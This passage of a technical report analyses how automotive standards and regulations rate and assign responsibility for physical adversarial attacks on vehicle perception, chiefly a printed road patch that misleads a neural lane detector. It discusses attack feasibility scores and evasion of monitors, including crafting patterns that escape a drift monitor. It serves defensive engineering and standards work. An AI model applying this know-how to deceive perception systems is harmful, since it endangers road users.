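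The follower's score is the better guide today. Breier and Hou explain that, under the standard, analysts rate elapsed time by what experts know at the time of the rating, and Sato and colleagues described their method in 2020. An analyst could reasonably have given the patch a 2 in a 2019 TARA, but the value should have risen after publication even if the car had not changed. For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou recommend rating the follower from the start, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade and published procedures spread in that time.

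They allow an exception when evidence shows that the attacker has to repeat the preparatory work for each target. The road patch partly qualifies. Sato and colleagues' attacker computes a pattern for a particular road and lane detector, so a follower cannot simply print someone else's. The follower has to record a drive and run the search again, but doesn't have to invent the search. The table assumes that this takes up to a week. A follower with only the published description might need a month and expert skills:

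4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 18

That is medium feasibility, with a risk value of 4.

A closed commercial system could also raise the score. If the follower needed confidential information about the lane detector, the total would rise from 12 to 19, again medium. But Breier and Hou would not add these points merely because the manufacturer keeps its design secret. They treat knowledge as public unless evidence shows that the attacker needs controlled information and cannot recover it from another unit of the same type. An attacker can buy the same model of car and study it for as long as they like, much as Tencent's team did with its Tesla.

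Ratings for attacks on the vehicle's network vary in a similar way. In a lane-keeping simulation, ud din and Ahmed compared two ways of falsifying the position data, both of which moved the car about 1.25 metres from its intended path. The first required confidential design data and scored 21 points, which gave it low feasibility and a risk value of 3. In the second, the attacker learned from recorded network traffic instead. That attack scored 8 points, which gave it high feasibility and a risk value of 5.

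### What the points leave out

Engineers in the industry have also criticized the attack-potential method. According to Breier and Hou, Greiner and colleagues report that it gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. An analyst rating the patch might call the window easy because a public road is open to everyone, or difficult because a 36-metre sheet in a live lane attracts attention. Rating it difficult raises the follower's total to 18 and lowers the risk value from 5 to 4.

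The generic scale also has no entries for what makes a neural network hard to fool. A proposed international standard, described in *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* from the British standards body BSI, would adapt attack potential to image recognition, including for autonomous driving. The proposal states that evaluators cannot apply the generic table to deep learning without modification or extra guidance. The adapted table would include factors such as computing time, the number of queries to the network and how noticeable the attack is.

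The proposal is meant for laboratories that evaluate IT products, but the attack-potential method in ISO/SAE 21434 also comes from ISO/IEC 18045. For autonomous driving, the proposal recommends assuming that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its training data and defences. The manufacturer would then get no points for keeping the design secret. ISO lists the proposed standard as under development, with comments being circulated.

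None of the five factors measures whether anyone would notice the attack. ud din and Ahmed found that the method gave the maximum risk value of 5 to an attack that triggered monitors in at most 2.4% of samples, and the same value to four attacks that at least one monitor flagged most of the time. They propose multiplying the part of the risk value above 1 by an evasion factor *E*, the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses. For a severe impact and high feasibility, this gives

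1 + 4 × *E*

The formula is not part of the standard and was designed for software that monitors network traffic. Such monitors would probably not help against the patch, because every message on the network is genuine. The driver might notice, but fewer than a quarter of participants in Sato and colleagues' user study chose to take over in time. Treating the driver as the monitor would therefore put *E* above 0.75 and the follower's risk value between 4 and 5. This is only a rough illustration, because the study recorded participants' choices, not an alarm rate.

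### When distance decides the rating

The attack-vector method rates feasibility only by the attacker's distance from the item, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe as both logical and physical. In the standard's example, feasibility is high for network attacks, medium for adjacent, low for local and very low for physical ones. This order makes sense for computer intrusions because an attacker who needs to open a control unit has to find the car first, while one who can attack through the internet does not.

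The road patch does not fit any of the four categories. The attack uses neither a network nor local access to a computer. "Physical" is for attackers who need physical access to the component, and the person laying the patch never touches the car. "Adjacent" normally refers to an attacker within range of a short-range connection. The light from the patch travels only a short distance, but the attacker may have left hours before the car arrives.

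An analyst who has to choose will probably pick "physical", because a person has to go to a place and put something there. The feasibility is then very low and, for a severe impact, the risk value is 2. Pavlitska and colleagues gave their sticker medium feasibility because it requires physical proximity, but the example gives that rating only to adjacent attacks. With medium feasibility, the risk value for the same impact would be 4.

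The method based on CVSS has the same weakness, because its factor for a physical attack is only 0.20. Even with the other factors at their highest values, the score cannot exceed

8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91

Any value up to 1.05 counts as very low. The formula does not include how well the lane detector resists attack. Breier and Hou describe the same problem with hardware attacks, where an open debugging port and a well-protected security chip receive the same rating because both require physical access. By the same logic, a lane detector that follows any printed pattern would receive the same rating as one that resists them all.

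| Method | Assumption | Feasibility of the patch | Risk value for a severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack potential | First designer | Very low | 2 |
| Attack potential | Follower with only the description | Medium | 4 |
| Attack potential | Follower with working software | High | 5 |
| Attack vector | Physical | Very low | 2 |
| Attack vector | Adjacent | Medium | 4 |
| CVSS | Physical | Very low | 2 |

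A very low feasibility rating can keep the patch from affecting the results. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains that when several attack paths lead to the same threat scenario, the scenario takes the feasibility of the easiest one. Suppose an attacker can also falsify the lane data by forging network messages, with medium feasibility. If the patch has very low feasibility, the scenario stays at medium and its risk value at 4, the same as if the analysis had left the patch out. Engineers might then authenticate the messages and consider the risk treated. If the patch has high feasibility, the risk value rises to 5, and the engineers have to address the patch as well.

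### Simpler ways to cause a crash

A sceptic might argue that attackers have little reason to print a neural-network attack when a rock in the road would also cause a crash. Breier and Hou make this argument precise. One attack path dominates another if it can cause all the same damage and requires no more of the attacker on any of the five factors. A manufacturer can then justify spending less effort on the dominated path, provided that no control in the item can remove the dominant one.

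An attack with a rock requires less than one with a patch on every factor, so the comparison depends on the damage scenario. If the scenario is "a collision injures the occupants", the rock is the easier way to cause it. If the scenario is "lane centring steers the car into oncoming traffic", the rock does not cause that damage. The rock also does not compromise the lane-centring function, so it is not an attack path to the threat scenario that the analyst is rating.

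White lines painted on the road are a closer alternative to the patch, since they deceive the same lane detector and require less skill. But they rarely worked on the marked roads in Sato and colleagues' tests, so they are a poor reason to ignore the patch, which often works.

Physical attacks on perception may still be rare. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* notes that a highly successful attack may pose little danger if it is conspicuous, expensive or hard to deploy. A feasibility rating measures how easily an attacker could lay the patch, but not whether anyone wants to. A carmaker may retain the risk because it expects such attacks to be rare, but it should record that reason rather than express it as a very low feasibility rating.

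### Telling a supplier how strong the defence must be

Carmakers usually buy cameras and perception software from suppliers, so they need a way to specify how much resistance to attack they want. The joint ISO and SAE working group is preparing ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a companion to ISO/SAE 21434 that introduces targeted attack feasibility (TAF) for this purpose. TAF specifies the feasibility rating an attack should have after engineers apply their controls (Wooderson, 2025, *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*).

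In an example from Lightman's *Overview of PAS 8475* (2025), a carmaker orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The carmaker sets a target of TAF 1 for the component's communication path, which means the controls must reduce the feasibility of a given attack to medium. The supplier can choose how to do this, and the carmaker does not have to disclose the rest of its design. Lightman and Wooderson both expected TAF to appear in an informative annex, as guidance rather than a requirement. DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026) lists a draft dated July 2026, and Breier and Hou describe the document as under publication.

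A carmaker could set the same target for the road patch. The follower with working software scores 12, and medium feasibility starts at 14. If a new defence forced every attacker to spend up to a month preparing a patch, the time score would rise from 1 to 4 and the total to 15. The supplier would have met TAF 1, and the risk value would fall from 5 to 4. If the defence required six months, the total would rise to 28, which means very low feasibility. Changing the time score alone could not produce a low feasibility rating, because the example scale has no time score between 4 and 17.

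The claim that a defence adds a month to an attacker's work needs evidence. For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou give a component no credit for resistance until the required evidence exists. If someone has published an attack on the same family of components and the possible impact is major or severe, they generally require test results from production-representative hardware. They do not apply this rule to cameras, but it would suit the road patch, and a supplier could run the patch's published method against its own lane detector.

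PAS 8475 also develops cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which set how rigorously engineers must work on a cybersecurity goal. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2026) derives the level from the impact and the attack vector. In the current standard's example, a severe impact with a physical vector gives CAL2, the second of four levels and the lowest given to a severe impact. If the analyst classifies the patch's attack vector as physical, the goal of resisting the patch receives CAL2 even when the attack-potential method gives the patch the maximum risk value.

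Lightman explains this choice by saying that a CAL should depend on stable factors, because risk can change over time. The patch's attack potential did change when Sato and colleagues published their method. The attack vector is stable, but it is uninformative for the patch. The low CAL may not always matter in practice, since Wooderson notes that engineers develop each component to the highest CAL among its requirements. A camera could be assigned a higher CAL because of a remote attack on its firmware, although its engineers might then apply the extra rigour to the firmware and not to the lane detector.

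A carmaker that sets a TAF therefore has to specify the rating method too. The attack-vector method rates the patch's feasibility as very low if the patch is classed as a physical attack, so the supplier would meet the target without changing the lane detector.

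## How safety analysis treats a deliberately altered scene

Safety engineers already look for marks that confuse a lane detector, because tar seams and worn paint can do so by accident. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, gives them a way to trace how such a mark could lead to a crash, and the same steps can be applied to an attacker's road patch. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, and researchers have interpreted that exclusion differently. A safety team that includes the patch also can't get much evidence from long test drives, which can show that accidental triggers are rare but reveal almost nothing about a pattern that someone designs and places on purpose.

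### A tar seam and a road patch

ISO describes the causes of such an accident as a chain. A triggering condition in the driving scenario activates a functional insufficiency in one element of the system, such as the lane detector. That element produces a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. If no other element corrects it, the vehicle behaves hazardously. Harm follows if the surroundings make that behaviour dangerous and nobody regains control in time.

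| Step | Tar seam (invented example) | Road patch |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A road crew seals a crack | An attacker wants to cause a crash |
| Triggering condition | A dark strip runs diagonally across the lane | A printed sheet lies in the lane |
| Functional insufficiency | The lane detector can mistake marks on the asphalt for the shape of the lane | The same |
| Output insufficiency | The detected lane bends to the left | The same |
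| Hazardous behaviour | The car steers out of its lane | The same |
| Conditions for harm | A truck happens to be coming the other way | The attacker has picked a road with oncoming trucks |

ISO's definitions do not require a triggering condition to be accidental. A triggering condition is a "specific condition of a scenario", and a scenario can include the actions of any person in it, such as laying a sheet on the road.

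*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists two kinds of functional insufficiency, incomplete requirements and technical limitations, and the patch may expose both. The specification may contain no requirement about printed patterns. In a similar example from ISO, a system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits it. The detector may also be unable to tell the pattern from a lane line.

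*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes a triggering condition as a combination of scenario conditions that leads to a dangerously wrong output. For a tar seam, these might be a certain angle, a wet surface and a low sun, which would have to coincide by chance. An attacker can design a pattern for the conditions on a particular road and lay it when those conditions occur.

The tar seam and the patch may not trigger exactly the same insufficiency. The Tesla that Tencent tested handled poor markings well but followed a few small stickers. A pattern that an attacker finds by searching for a network's weaknesses need not resemble anything a road crew leaves behind. Training a detector on thousands of tar seams might therefore fix the accidental problem without stopping the patch from working.

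The patch could also cause harm when the driver is attentive, because it can take effect before the driver reacts. In ISO's example of a Level 2 motorway system, by contrast, harm requires a wrong trajectory, an inattentive driver and a monitoring camera that fails to notice the inattention.

Other physical perception attacks also have accidental counterparts. One car's lidar can interfere with another's, and an advertisement can contain a picture of a stop sign. ISO mentions that vibration can make a badly placed sensor's output noisy, which is a mild version of the effect of playing a tone at an accelerometer. A safety team may have analysed all of these without considering an attacker.

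### What ISO 21448 includes and excludes

Whether the patch is in scope could depend on several phrases in ISO 21448, some in the scope clause and others in the introduction's table matching causes of hazardous events to standards.

| Wording, quoted or summarized | Treatment | Fit with the road patch |
|---|---|---|
| "cybersecurity threats" | Excluded | Depends on what the term means |
| Deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use ("feature abuse") | Excluded | Poor |
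| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | Included | Poor |
| Effects of the vehicle's surroundings, such as other users, passive infrastructure and weather | Included | Good |
| Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | Included | Good |
| "Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" | Assigned to ISO/SAE 21434 | Depends on what counts as a security vulnerability |

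The attacker who lays the patch does not fall under "misuse by other road participants", although the phrase seems to describe them. ISO defines misuse as using the system in a way the manufacturer did not intend, and the attacker does not use the system at all. A note to the definition also excludes use intended to cause harm.

Feature abuse describes a road-patch attack no better, because the victim is using lane centring exactly as the manufacturer intended. The term suits a driver who, for example, tapes a photograph over the monitoring camera.

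That leaves the two entries about security and the two about surroundings and algorithms. ISO 21448 defines 34 terms, but not "cybersecurity threat".

### Who is responsible for the patch

On one reading, the safety team can leave the patch out because it is a deliberate attack and therefore a cybersecurity threat. The note on misuse supports this reading, since it also excludes people who mean to cause harm. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, takes this view and does not discuss security, on the grounds that SOTIF "explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks".

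The other reading classifies the attack by how it works. ISO's table assigns an attack to cybersecurity only if it exploits a vehicle's security vulnerabilities. A lane detector that follows marks on the asphalt has poor perception, and ISO names a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as a typical SOTIF problem. On this reading, the patch is part of the vehicle's surroundings, whoever put it there. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* comes close to this position. It treats SOTIF's idea of a performance limitation as compatible with evaluating sensor attacks, and bases its method on the SOTIF improvement cycle.

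Both papers appeared before ISO published the final standard in June 2022, so they are better evidence of how researchers understood SOTIF than of what the current text means. The current text slightly favours the first reading, because it excludes cybersecurity threats in the scope clause, which carries more weight than a table in the introduction.

Intent is an awkward basis for separating safety from security. A road-safety charity might show a stop sign on a digital billboard, and an attacker might insert the same picture into an advertisement, so the car would receive the same light in both cases. A SOTIF team that tests how the car responds to the charity's billboard has also tested its response to that attack, whether or not it calls the result security evidence.

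The two standards leave a gap only when the teams applying them define a cybersecurity threat differently. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the patch if it is a cybersecurity threat. Otherwise, the exclusion in ISO 21448 does not apply, and SOTIF covers it.

| | Security team covers every deliberate attack | Security team covers only electronic break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety team excludes every deliberate attack** | Security team analyses the patch | Nobody analyses the patch |
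| **Safety team excludes only electronic break-ins** | Both teams analyse the patch | Safety team analyses the patch |

A carmaker can avoid the gap in the top right cell by writing down one definition that both teams use.

### Why test mileage cannot bound the risk

Nobody can list every mark that might confuse a lane detector, so a SOTIF team also has to evaluate the risk from scenarios it has not identified. Much of the evidence comes from driving. The team first sets an acceptance criterion, such as ISO's example of a reasonable accident rate derived from traffic statistics. It then sets a validation target, such as a set number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour.

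The mathematics is simple if dangerous lane departures occur independently at a constant average rate of *λ* per kilometre. The chance of seeing none in *N* kilometres is

e^(−*λN*)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−*λN*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln(20)/*N* ≈ 3/*N*

After 10 million kilometres without a departure, the upper bound on the departure rate is 3 per 10 million kilometres. If the true rate were any higher, the test cars would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one departure. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a maximum acceptable rate. Showing by driving alone that a system meets that rate would take about 3 million kilometres without an event.

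The bound applies to future driving only if future scenes resemble the test scenes. For tar seams, it is fair to conclude that a triggering condition the cars did not meet in 10 million kilometres is probably rare, because road crews do not place seams where a particular lane detector will fail. An attacker chooses such a place for a patch, so the absence of patches from the test is no evidence of how often they will appear later.

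The attack can be separated from ordinary driving in a small formula. The total rate of dangerous departures per kilometre is approximately

*r* + *a* × *h*

Here *r* is the rate from accidental causes, *a* is the number of patches a car meets per kilometre, and *h* is the chance that a patch makes it leave its lane. During the test drives *a* is zero, so the results would be the same whether *h* was zero or 97.5%. The higher figure is the success rate of the least visible patches on Sato and colleagues' recorded drives.

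A carmaker could argue that *a* will stay tiny. If its cars drive a billion kilometres in a year and ten of them leave their lanes because of a patch, that adds only 1 in 100 million per kilometre, a thirtieth of the bound from the test. The carmaker may well be right, but it would have to support the claim with evidence about attackers, such as their motives and the incidents on record, rather than with the test mileage.

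The value of *a* can also change abruptly, for example when someone publishes a tool that designs patches or copies an attack that made the news. Attackers are likely to choose systems and roads for which *h* is high, so *a* and *h* rise together. A pattern that works on one car should also work on others with the same detector and camera position, so failures may cluster at one place instead of occurring independently across the network.

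Driving conditions drift away from the data engineers used in development. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors that compare what a vehicle encounters with its training data. When the two differ too much, engineers can change the system or restrict where it operates. Such a monitor might flag a strange pattern on the road, but an attacker who knows about the monitor could search for a pattern that misleads the lane detector without triggering an alert. Test drives on ordinary roads would not reveal that weakness either.

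### Exposure in the hazard analysis

Functional safety has the same difficulty in a coarser form. In a HARA under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). As Abbaspour and colleagues explain, these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Combinations below ASIL A are labelled QM (quality management) and need no special safety measures under the standard.

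When a car steers into oncoming traffic faster than the driver can react, severity and controllability both get the highest rating, so the result depends on exposure.

| Exposure | Meaning | ASIL at S3 and C3 |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Very low probability | A |
| E2 | Low probability | B |
| E3 | Medium probability | C |
| E4 | High probability | D |

Exposure normally describes how often a vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm. If the analyst describes the situation as "driving beside oncoming traffic", which is common, the event may receive ASIL D. If the analyst instead describes it as "driving over a malicious patch", the event will probably receive E1 and ASIL A, three levels lower, even though the harm is identical.

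The first wording is the better use of the method, because a patch is a cause of wrong steering rather than a driving situation. But with that wording, a high ASIL gives less protection than it appears to, because it requires more rigorous work to prevent and control faults in the steering system's hardware and software, and a lane detector misled by a patch has no such fault.

E1 would also misrepresent the attack, because an exposure class describes how often vehicles encounter a situation in normal use. An attacker can wait for heavy traffic and choose a bend or a bridge so that the wrong steering happens in a dangerous situation. The TARA avoids this particular problem because it rates an attack's feasibility instead of its frequency.

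Pavlitska and colleagues include deliberate attacks in the HARA half of their joint workflow. One of their hazards is a misclassification caused by adversarial inputs. They rate it C3 because a car at Level 4 or above cannot fall back on a driver, and they set a safety goal of robustness against manipulation of the sensor inputs or the environment. The safety team then has a written goal that covers the road patch, but the analysis still requires an exposure rating that nobody can derive from traffic data.

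The SOTIF risk evaluation initially uses only severity and controllability, whereas HARA also uses exposure. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a hands-off driving system that mistakes an ordinary road for a nearby motorway and offers to steer. In the HARA, they rate the event S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. In the SOTIF analysis, they give it the same severity and controllability ratings, and because both are above zero, the team has to assess the remaining risk. A low exposure rating therefore could not exclude the road patch from the analysis at this stage. The team considers frequency later, when it compares the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion expressed as events per kilometre.

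### Criteria that do not depend on frequency

SOTIF accepts some evidence that does not require an attack rate. Once a team knows about a triggering condition, it can test the car's response directly. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers combine a triggering condition with an operational situation into a test scenario and then set pass and fail criteria for the vehicle's response. A road patch on a two-lane road at 45 mph would be one such scenario. The outcome depends only on *h*, so it is meaningful even if nobody can estimate *a*.

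A test covers only the patches the team tried, so a car that does not respond to ten published patterns may still follow an eleventh that someone designed after studying the car.

ISO also gives an example of an acceptance criterion based on what drivers can control. A team can compare an unwanted lane-keeping intervention with a gust of side wind and limit the system's steering authority accordingly. That limit would work whatever had misled the detector, but for a system like OpenPilot it would have to be drastic. Because sideways displacement grows with the cube of time, delaying the lane departure from 0.9 seconds to the 2.5 seconds that drivers need to react would mean reducing the maximum steering rate by a factor of

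(2.5/0.9)³ ≈ 21

OpenPilot's steering limit would fall from 25 degrees per second to about 1.2, and a car that steers so slowly might not be able to follow a sharp bend. The calculation is rough, but it shows why a carmaker cannot rely on a steering limit alone and ignore the lane detector.

Abbaspour and colleagues list broader principles for accepting risk. One is that a system should be at least as good overall as a competent driver or the system it replaces. A lane-centring system could meet this standard on average and still steer off the road at a patch that a human driver would cross without trouble. Another is to reduce risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable. This principle fits the patch better because a team can adopt a cheap and effective defence without first agreeing on how many attackers there are.

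### Adversarial inputs in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 mentions machine learning only in general terms. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle systems that contain AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers the whole life of an AI system, including safety requirements, training data, testing and monitoring on the road.

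Much of this applies to adversarial inputs. Pavlitska and colleagues write that ISO/PAS 8800 lists robustness among the safety-related properties of an AI model and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (adding altered copies of images to the training set). They consider it the most comprehensive of the standards they compared in covering risks specific to machine learning. The table of contents of ISO's August 2024 draft also includes robust learning and the handling of data unlike the training set.

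The boundary with security is less clear than in ISO 21448. ISO's published scope covers undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. A false lane caused by a patch is an output insufficiency, and the scope does not exclude cybersecurity threats. But it does not mention attackers, and the introduction's table of related publications contains no cybersecurity standard.

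ISO/PAS 8800 also leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and similar standards. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that the AI safety work starts only after engineers have completed the safety analyses and written requirements for the whole system. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but this has not been done for Level 3 systems. If the SOTIF team has excluded the patch because it is an attack, the people who train the lane detector may therefore receive no requirement that the detector resist it.

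Developers can still find the problem themselves. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, new requirements can come from a safety analysis of the AI system or from weaknesses that appear after cars are on the road. A developer who tests the detector with printed patterns and sees it fail has grounds to add a requirement.

Whether developers run such a test depends on how they interpret robustness. Abbaspour and colleagues derive an example requirement for software that checks whether a car is inside its permitted area. Accuracy must fall by less than 1% despite satellite-navigation errors of up to five metres, noisy or blurred camera images, and light to moderate rain or fog. These disturbances all occur naturally, so a team that copied the requirement would not test a road patch, though Abbaspour and colleagues describe the example as a proof of concept and not a complete list.

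The term "adversarial testing" can be equally misleading. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper on large language models in vehicles, notes that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests adversarial testing as one method for value alignment, which means making a model act as people intend. The tests are used there to find harmful capabilities or problems in use. A supplier could therefore report that it had done adversarial testing without ever placing a printed pattern in front of a camera.

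ISO has since decided to revise the document. The decision is dated 10 February 2026 in the Serbian standards institute's copy of ISO's record. The revision could state whether robustness includes resistance to patterns designed to mislead the model, and which team must provide the evidence.

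## What regulations and product standards require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires carmakers to assess a new model's cybersecurity risks before selling it in the European Union. Its threat list includes manipulating the information a sensor collects but does not mention altered road signs or markings. American guidance mentions altered signs and false lidar signals, but it is not binding. Newer rules for automated driving require manufacturers to argue that their systems are safe, but they exclude lane centring, the function that the road patch attacks.

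### An early official warning

In 2021, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues warned in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* that someone could mislead a vehicle with paint on the road or hide a stop sign from it with stickers. They wrote for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They noted that such attacks may not require access to the vehicle's internal systems, whereas vehicle cybersecurity work had usually focused on digital systems. In one of their demonstrations, a sticker-like pattern on an image of a "keep right" sign made a recognition system label the sign "priority road".

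The report recommended that manufacturers check AI models and data for weaknesses throughout a system's life, not just once during development, and that automotive, machine-learning and cybersecurity specialists work in the same teams. It acknowledged that its evidence came from theory and controlled experiments, and it did not commit the Commission to any policy.

Regulators have responded unevenly. The American road-safety agency listed similar attacks in its guidance the following year, and the EU included adversarial examples in its AI Act in 2024. The UN threat list, which manufacturers must consider to sell cars in the EU, still doesn't mention paint on the road or stickers on signs.

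### What Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155 comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where governments agree on common vehicle rules. It works through type approval, in which an authority certifies a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. It covers cars with at least one electronic control unit, so it applies to a car with lane centring whatever its level of automation.

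The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, the processes it uses to find and treat risks. For each vehicle type, it must also carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the vehicle in proportion to the risks and test the protection. These requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. A manufacturer might therefore submit a TARA that omits the road patch, and the authority would have to decide whether it was still exhaustive.

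UNECE's text requires the assessment to cover all the threats in Annex 5 "as well as any other relevant risk", so the authority has grounds to object if a manufacturer omits an attack merely because the annex does not mention it. The drafting group's co-chair told governments in 2019 that the group's work did not aim to list all risks, according to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

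A manufacturer that wanted to omit the patch could cite the regulation's definition of cyber security, under which vehicles and their functions are "protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". The regulation does not define "cyber threat", and the manufacturer could claim that a printed sheet on the road does not threaten any component. But the definition also covers the vehicle's functions, and the regulation defines a threat broadly as a potential cause of an unwanted incident. An example in Annex 5 also weakens the manufacturer's claim.

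### A magnet beside the gearbox

Most of Annex 5 concerns servers, communication channels, software updates and stored data. Four entries could arguably cover a physical perception attack.

| Entry | Threat | Protection listed in Annex 5 | Fit with a laser aimed at a lidar | Fit with the road patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Someone impersonates the sender of a message, such as another vehicle or a navigation satellite | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages | Poor | Poor |
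| 6.1 | The vehicle accepts information from an unreliable or untrusted source | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages | Poor | Poor |
| 16.3 | Someone interferes with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Apply security controls to systems with remote access | Arguable | Poor |
| 32.1 | Someone manipulates the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorized access | Good | Arguable |

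Annex 5 therefore includes sensor deception, alongside false messages and satellite signals. Entry 32.1 gives the example of using a magnet to tamper with a Hall effect sensor, which detects magnetic fields, connected to the gearbox. The magnet does not enter a network or alter software, and the sensor may measure the field correctly. The vehicle goes wrong because the field no longer reflects what the gearbox is doing. The road patch misleads a lane-centring system in much the same way.

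The two attacks differ in where the attacker acts. The attacker has to place the magnet close to the sensor, and the entry is listed under physical manipulation of systems. A manufacturer could argue that laying a sheet on the road does not manipulate any vehicle system. That argument would be harder to make for a laser or a tone, which acts directly on a sensor.

The listed protection would not help against any of these attacks, because measures against unauthorized access cannot stop light from a laser or a patch. If a listed measure is irrelevant or insufficient, the regulation requires the manufacturer to implement another appropriate one. For attacks that falsify driving data, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources. For lane centring, that would mean having an independent way of finding the lane.

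The UN has revised the annex without adding cameras or road markings. In 2023 the World Forum unanimously adopted a proposal to improve the explanations and examples for spoofing threats (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023), but the examples in entry 4.1 are still about messages. In September 2026, the group responsible for the regulation was working on vehicles built in several stages, arrangements between approval authorities, component approvals and software identification. None of the activities GlobalAutoRegs lists concerns attacks on perception.

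### From the assessment to a defence

Listing the patch in the risk assessment does not guarantee a defence against it. Protection only has to be proportionate, and the authority tests a sample of the manufacturer's security measures, focusing on high risks. A manufacturer that used the attack-vector method and gave the patch a risk value of 2 might do little about it, and the authority might never test it.

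Other provisions make that outcome less likely. Manufacturers have to keep their risk assessments current and report on new attacks at least once a year, so a manufacturer would have to reconsider a low rating if someone released software that designs road patches. UNECE also requires authorities to employ people who understand automotive risk assessment, citing ISO/SAE 21434 and the functional safety and SOTIF standards as examples. An assessor with that background may recognize a perception problem that a network specialist would miss.

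The vehicle also has to provide data that lets investigators analyse attempted or successful attacks. After a crash caused by a patch, they would probably need the camera images or a record of the detected lane as well as the network logs.

### American guidance on sensor manipulation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, deals with sensors more directly. Its *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022) updates guidance from 2016 and takes account of ISO/SAE 21434. In recommendation G.6, NHTSA advises manufacturers to consider the risks of sensor vulnerabilities and signal manipulation. NHTSA's examples, as reproduced in Upstream's *NHTSA Updates US Cybersecurity Guidelines for Vehicles*, are GPS spoofing, road sign modification, jamming and spoofing of lidar and radar, camera blinding, and "excitation of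 machine learning false positives".

These examples cover much of the published research. Stickers on a stop sign are a road sign modification, and a phantom pedestrian is a false positive. The road patch is not on the list, but the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive, and a false lane is close to a false positive. NHTSA treats sensor manipulation as a cybersecurity risk, along with altered software and firmware. This makes it hard for a manufacturer to argue that an attack is outside cybersecurity just because nobody broke into the vehicle.

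Manufacturers need to do very little to follow the guidance, however. G.6 is a general recommendation (hence the "G"), not a technical one, and it sets no test or required level of resistance. A manufacturer could follow it by considering attacks that use stickers on road signs and deciding to do nothing about them. *NHTSA Publishes Final Cybersecurity Best Practices*, by the law firm Hunton, describes the guidance as non-binding, so a manufacturer could also ignore it. NHTSA can still order recalls for safety defects under separate legislation.

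### The EU's rules for automated vehicles

In the EU, fully automated vehicles need approval for their driving system as well as their cybersecurity. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route between hubs, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer must show that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios throughout its life.

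The 2022 text's definition of operational safety is broad enough to cover physical perception attacks. It includes hazards from functional insufficiencies, with "false/missed detection" as the example, and from infrastructure and other surroundings. Unlike the scope of ISO 21448, it does not exclude cybersecurity threats. If a patch makes an automated shuttle detect a false lane, the resulting hazard fits the definition regardless of who laid the patch or why.

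A manufacturer also cannot dismiss the patch just because it is rare, since the regulation's critical scenarios include "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". But a risk is unreasonable only if the overall level of risk is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations, so good average performance could offset a failure to handle patches.

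### The new UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the World Forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They consist of two instruments with a common technical basis. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm overview, UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. The other instrument, a Global Technical Regulation, is a non-binding template that countries including the United States and China can turn into national rules.

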